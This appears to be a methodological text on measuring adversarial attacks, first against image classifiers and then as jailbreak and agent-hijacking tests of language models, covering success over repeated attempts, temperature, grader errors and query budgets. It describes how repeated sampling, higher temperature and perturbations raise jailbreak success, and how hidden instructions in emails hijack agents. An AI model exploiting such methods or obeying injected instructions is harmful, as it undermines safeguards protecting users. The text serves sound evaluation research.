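*Dashed Line Defense* proposes a defence, DLD, that alters the scores a model returns but leaves the label unchanged. The main test ran the standard Square Attack and three versions with different search rules on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per picture. It compared DLD with RND, which adds random noise to the input, and AAA, which also alters scores. The measure was the share of pictures that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after the attack.

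| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Lowest of the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| RND, less noise | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| RND, more noise | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, sine version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| AAA, linear version | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The linear version of AAA is the best defence under the standard attack but the worst under the strongest version of the attack tested against each defence. The query budget, bound and images were the same in both cases, so changing the attack's search rule was enough to reverse the ranking.

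DLD has the highest accuracy in the last column, at 60.9%, but this figure partly reflects a very weak attack. The version of the attack that was most effective against DLD left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, whereas the standard attack left it with 1.6%. In the ℓ2 test, with a bound of 10 and 1,500 queries, the same version left 70.6% accuracy with DLD and 69.8% without it. DLD may well be a strong defence, but a better attack could reduce its accuracy much further.

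*Dashed Line Defense* also gives a mathematical reason why more queries might not help the standard search. For a randomised version of the defence, the probability of success with unlimited queries is at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

Here τ is the width of the intervals within which the defence distorts the correct label's lead, and ε is a limit on how much one step can change the true lead. The defence chooses between two distortions at each step, and p is the probability that it chooses the one that lets the search continue. The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the probability is at most one in 2,048. A success curve could then be flat at any budget even though adversarial examples exist.

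The theorem assumes that the original lead is at least τ and that the attack accepts only changes that appear to help, so it does not cover attacks with other search rules. The standard attack still succeeded on 27.7% of pictures against the non-randomised DLD, so real pictures and search steps probably often fall outside these assumptions.

### Checks on a claim of robustness

Rerunning a failed attack with a larger budget shows whether it ran out of queries. If it still fails, the search may be stuck, so a claim of robustness needs other checks too.

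Repeating an experiment with several random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. *Dashed Line Defense* reports one run per experiment with a single seed. Under the standard attack, DLD and the linear version of AAA differ by 1.1 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, because with 1,000 pictures each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, before counting the attack's random choices. The gap of almost 39 points in the other column is far too large to be due to chance.

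The way researchers combine results from different seeds also changes the query budget they measure. Averaging five runs of 2,500 queries each estimates the success rate at 2,500 queries, but counting a picture as broken if any of the five runs succeeds measures an attack with a budget of 12,500.

Settings chosen for an undefended model may be poor for a defended one, so the attack needs retuning. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, changing the surrogate networks raised BASES's success rate on the hardened Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55% but reduced it on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. Testing with only one set of surrogates would have understated the attack's strength on one of the two models. The DLD researchers tuned their versions of Square Attack to favour the attacker, which makes their test more convincing than one with default settings.

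A second kind of attack can expose a weakness that the first one misses. Djilani and colleagues tested a model that combines a hardened network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse than much lower-ranked models against seven attacks that use surrogates. *Dashed Line Defense* tests its defence only with Square Attack, because BlackboxBench ranks it as the strongest score-based attack. Two other score-based attacks were too weak in initial tests to be informative. The paper places label-only attacks outside the defence's scope, so its results apply only to attackers who use scores.

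Comparisons between defences also need to use the same underlying model. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) found that a higher learning rate in training could alone improve robustness to a 500-query Square Attack by up to 28%.

### One budget for several attacks

AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, gives every attack the same budget and compares each attack's results with the best that any attack in the pool achieved on each image. It mainly covers attacks with access to gradients, and it counts each forward or backward pass through the model as a query. A black-box attacker cannot run backward passes, which compute gradients, so 1,000 of these queries are not equivalent to 1,000 black-box queries.

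The comparison uses the curve of remaining accuracy against the perturbation bound. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area under this curve. AttackBench scores each attack by

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best)

where A₀ is the area if no attack took place, A is the area for the attack under test, and A_best is the area when each picture counts at the smallest distance any attack found. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result everywhere.

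Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that equal budgets waste queries when the aim is to test a model with several attacks together. Some attacks find nearly all they are going to find early on. Their method starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly makes the increase with the best ratio of

gain in score / extra queries

If giving one attack 100 queries would raise the combined score by 0.4 percentage points, and giving it 1,000 would raise it by 0.6, the first option gains 0.004 points per query and the second 0.0006. The attack therefore gets 100 queries, and the remaining 900 can go to another attack or a restart.

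In the resulting allocations, each run could have up to 1,000 queries, but the FMN attack got only 100 under the ℓ1 distance (the sum of all changes) and 200 under ℓ0 (the number of changed values), compared with 800 to 1,000 under ℓ∞. The best budget for an attack therefore depends on the distance measure and on which other attacks share the total.

On one CIFAR-10 model, with an ℓ1 bound of 12, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 5.3%. The combined attacks reduced it to 7.0% with 4,000 queries, 4.9% with 8,000 and 4.4% with 12,000, so the choice of budget decided which method looked stronger. The budget had much less effect on the ranking of models. Scionis and colleagues ranked 30 models within their datasets by the whole accuracy curve, and the order was the same at all three budgets in six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance measure. Changing the perturbation bound affected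 the ranking more. In AutoAttack's ℓ2 rankings, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the bound varied.

Their method can also save queries, because a larger run that includes a smaller one can lower a model's measured accuracy but never raise it. If a new model attacked with 4,000 queries is already less robust at every bound than an old one attacked with 12,000, researchers can reject it without running the rest. If it looks more robust, they have to run the full budget before concluding anything.

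The same approach could work for black-box attacks, since it needs only the distance each attack reaches after a given number of queries. Measuring this takes a full run of every attack on a set of training models, and the final budget does not include these runs. Scionis and colleagues caution that their current pool of attacks, all gradient-based, cannot fairly assess models that hide their gradients.

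### What a report has to state

Many of the uncertainties above exist because papers did not state their settings clearly, which would have taken only a few more lines. The table lists what another researcher needs to repeat a test, with invented entries for a HopSkipJump run.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and defence | ResNet-18, published weights, no defence, input scaling included in the model |
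| Pictures | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that the model classifies correctly, with their index numbers |
| Goal and bound | Untargeted, ℓ2 distance of at most 1.0, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| What the attacker has | Labels only, no surrogates, no extra pictures |
| Code | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox 1.20.1, unmodified |
| Settings | max_iter 50, max_eval 10,000, init_eval 100, init_size 100 |
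| Starting picture | Random noise, with failed starts counted as failures |
| Query budget | No separate limit; 50 iterations use about 24,600 queries |
| Counting | All inputs, including clean pictures and failed starts |
| Stopping and success | No early stop; success judged on the returned picture |
| Tuning | None; library defaults |
| Random seeds | Five, listed, with the success rate averaged over runs |
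| Time | Graphics processor model, inference batch size 64, one attack at a time |

A report should give the success rate at several budgets and the number of queries actually made, with failures shown separately. It should also state which limit ended the runs.

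## Attempt counts and length limits in tests of language models

Success is harder to measure in attacks on language models, which return text, than in attacks on image classifiers, where a program can compare two labels. Most tests of language models use a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model comply with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. The same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. A grader, which many papers call a judge, decides whether the reply was harmful, but it is usually another model and makes mistakes. Queries also differ in length. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reply can have a dozen tokens or several thousand.

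### Success on one attempt and in k attempts

An attempt consists of one prompt, one reply and one verdict. ASR@1 is the average share of harmful requests for which a single attempt succeeds. ASR@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. ASR@k cannot fall as k grows, like the success curve of an attack on a classifier.

If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

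ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. But requests differ in difficulty, so the last column below assumes 10 requests with a 15.5% chance per attempt and 90 with a 0.5% chance, which also average 2%.

| Attempts | All requests at 2% | 10 requests at 15.5%, 90 at 0.5% |
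|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Easy requests raise the average chance of success, but once an attack has succeeded on them, further attempts add nothing. Later increases in the success rate must come from the hard requests. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overstates the success rate whenever the chances differ between requests and k is more than 1.

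Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, calculate how much the curve flattens. The chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially for any single request, but the share of requests still unbroken can shrink only as k^(−b), where b depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. With b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to about a third. Jailbreak data on 159 requests fitted this pattern for most of the models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose curve rose faster because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow it down.

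### Measured curves

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent several small models undisguised harmful requests, up to 1,000 times each. The table gives success rates for two of the models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

| Attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | Gemma 3 1B, 0.7 | Gemma 3 1B, 1.0 |
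|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| 100 | 44% | 56% | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 71% | 45% | 51% |

If each attempt had a 12% chance of success against Llama, whatever the request, ten attempts would succeed on 72% of requests and 100 attempts on nearly all of them. The measured rates were 31% with ten attempts and at most 56% with 100.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an even flatter curve in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), which tested whether malicious instructions hidden in emails or files could take over an AI agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would be close to 100%.

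Some curves stay close to the simple formula for longer. In *SALSA* (2026), an attack on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, succeeded on 5% of requests with one sample, 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. The formula with p = 0.05 gives 54%, 92% and 99.4% for the last three. At 100 samples, the measured failure rate of 4% is nearly seven times the predicted 0.6%. These models are all old or small, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, though the shapes of the curves are more likely to carry over.

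Running 1,000 attempts per request is expensive, which makes extrapolation tempting. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, run n attempts per request and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the requests' different chances. They then estimate

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

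where α comes from the fit. A small α means that many requests have a chance near zero, so success grows slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

The new method's estimates of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break, although the true chance of success may be one in 300 per attempt. The new method's largest error was also an underestimate, of six points.

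The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts because their success rates grow at different speeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher success rate on one attempt than random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of the request. Within 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, their success rate rose from 83.3% to 92.6%, which cut their failure rate by more than half. ADV-LLM's success rate rose from 66.9% to 75.2%, which cut its failure rate by a quarter.

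### Temperature and reply length

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) calls this the dominant setting in robustness tests and objects that it ignores the range of replies a model can give. Replies can vary even at temperature 0 because of small numerical differences between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0, and testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

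A higher temperature can greatly raise the attack success rate over k attempts (ASR@k) without changing the rate for one attempt (ASR@1). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature.

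A higher temperature can raise ASR@49 without changing ASR@1. As an extreme example, suppose that at a low temperature 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so ASR@1 and ASR@49 are both 20%. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance on each attempt, ASR@1 is still 20%, but ASR@49 is nearly 100%. In the actual results, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

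Raising the temperature far enough makes the text incoherent. Beyer and colleagues found that success in 1,000 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a temperature near 1.0 and dropped sharply above it. But Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate in 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0. The models, requests and graders all differed, so the two results don't show whether 2.0 is too high in general.

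Reply length affects the measured rate as well. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests with its own grader, found that measured success fell as the target produced more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader makes different mistakes on long replies. They doubt that the replies became safer, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. A token limit can also cut off the harmful part of a reply before it is graded, for example when the limit is 256 tokens and the first 200 are warnings. Test reports should therefore state the token limit and how many replies reached it.

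### How a grader's mistakes add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the grader wrongly flags a share f of its replies as harmful. If the errors are independent, the measured ASR@k is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula as for real successes.

| Harmless replies flagged | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |

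A grader that correctly judges 99% of harmless replies would make a perfectly safe model look broken on most requests after 100 attempts at each. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain requests, so the number of requests wrongly counted as broken rises more slowly as attempts increase.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic graders against more than 6,000 human labels, covering five attacks on four models. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate under automatic grading but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. Precision here is the share of replies flagged as harmful that humans also considered harmful.

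The title refers to the finding that graders did little better than chance. The sample was hard to grade because people labelled only replies that one grader had already flagged. Plain refusals, which are easy to grade, were mostly missing. The result still matters for attack success rates, which depend entirely on flagged replies.

Beyer and colleagues view repeated attempts more favourably. Two people checked 400 flagged replies and agreed with the grader on 59% of those from single-reply tests and 54% of those from runs where only one of many replies was flagged. But most successful runs with 50 attempts had several flagged replies, and only one has to be genuine. If a share v of flagged replies is genuine and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of m flagged replies is genuine is 1 − (1 − v)ᵐ. With v at 54% and three flagged replies, that is 90%. Correcting for grader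 errors lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises its prompt step by step, from 65% to 62% in 50 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B.

The two studies' findings differ partly because they correct for grader errors in different ways. Multiplying the success rate by the grader's precision suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. If the test continues and finds several flagged replies, this correction lowers the rate too much, unless the grader keeps making the same mistake on the same request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

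Beyer and colleagues' corrected rates for single attempts also look too high. They say they multiplied the original rates by the precision of 59%, which would reduce GCG's rate on Llama from 32% to 19%, but their table lists 25%. The corrected advantage of repeated attempts may therefore be larger than they report.

Graders can also miss harmful replies. For one attempt, the expected measured rate is

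TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. One model still measures 60% and the other 46%. This happens if TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% for the first model, and 76% and 16% for the second. Using the same grader throughout does not make a comparison fair if its errors differ between models.

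*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends that papers report the grader's precision and recall (TPR) on a sample of replies labelled by people. Its own tests used 596 such replies. Surrounding an unchanged harmful text with harmless framing reversed the verdicts of general chat models used as graders in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 6.7% for a classifier built for the task.

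### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and are measured accurately enough. They show that a published comparison on Llama 2 13B fails the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first attack had 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG had one. If each reply to a request had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. They liken the published comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

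Repeating the plain request is a useful baseline for any attack that makes many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% this way at temperature 2.0. On the same model and requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 variants. The five-point gap means little because the graders differed, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

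The requests also have to be harmful for repeated attempts to measure how often a model's safeguards fail. Some of the 160 requests in that earlier study asked for ordinary information, such as tips for using adult dating apps, so repeating them only measures how often the model is willing to help.

Rankings of models can also change with the number of attempts. In Beyer and colleagues' tests with GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B on one attempt (attack success rates of 25% and 32%) but less safe in 50 (73% and 65%). Both rankings are valid, because the one-attempt rate measures how often a single attempt succeeds and the 50-attempt rate measures how often an attacker who can keep trying succeeds.

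### Original settings or a common budget

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code for 30 attacks. They first tested each attack under conditions as close as possible to its paper's. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, in either direction. The largest increase, from 68% to 88%, came partly from stronger retries. They list default token limits among the likely causes of the largest decrease, from 72% to 56%.

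They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same grader, but kept each attack's original configuration rather than giving them all the same query or token budget. They plotted success rate against the mean number of tokens per query, where a "query" is one harmful request from the test set and may take many attempts. PAIR and GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens than most attacks. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR had competitive rates with far fewer tokens.

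Keeping the original settings is the right choice for checking a published result, and it avoids cutting short an attack that needs a long search. But a higher success rate may then only reflect a larger budget. Fang and colleagues report, for example, that attacks which refine their prompts using the target's replies had the highest average success rate of four families, at 60.3% across all models. Some of that lead may come from their longer searches. On GPT-4, these attacks beat those that try many random variants by 71.5% to 45.0%, but on GPT-5.1 they lost by 26.8% to 50.9%. Budgets are a less likely explanation for this reversal, since the settings stayed the same.

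Giving every attack the same budget shows which one does best with given resources. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allows each method five attempts per request and reports the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within those five. It also reports the average number of attempts, counting each failure as five, and lists token use separately. The success rates for one and three attempts come from the same runs.

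The result depends on whether the budget counts attempts or tokens. Suppose attack A needs 20 attempts of 300 tokens each, and attack B needs four attempts of 5,000 tokens each. A limit of four attempts lets B finish but stops A after 1,200 tokens. A limit of 6,000 tokens lets A finish but allows B only one attempt. Token counts are usually closer to the real cost than attempt counts, although providers often charge different prices for input and output tokens, as with the cost-weighted queries described earlier.

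Tokens sent to the target can still miss most of the work. Beyer and colleagues compare attacks by computation, which for one pass through a model is roughly 2 × parameters × tokens. By this measure, one optimisation step of GCG costs about as much as 90 replies of 256 tokens. A run of 250 steps that ends with a single graded reply therefore uses as much computation as more than 20,000 replies, though a table of attempts would list it as one. (GCG needs the model's gradients, so this applies to researchers with their own copy.)

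Researchers can avoid much of the choice by running each attack at its original settings and publishing a log of every attempt, with its token counts and verdict. If a request has c successes in n independent attempts, then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimates its success rate in k attempts for any k up to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Two successes in 100 attempts give 19% for k = 10. This doesn't work for attacks that learn from earlier replies, because their attempts are not interchangeable. For those, readers can cut the log off at a chosen number of attempts or tokens, as long as the attack does not plan its search around its total budget. Such logs are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own comparison because the existing logs lacked the necessary detail.
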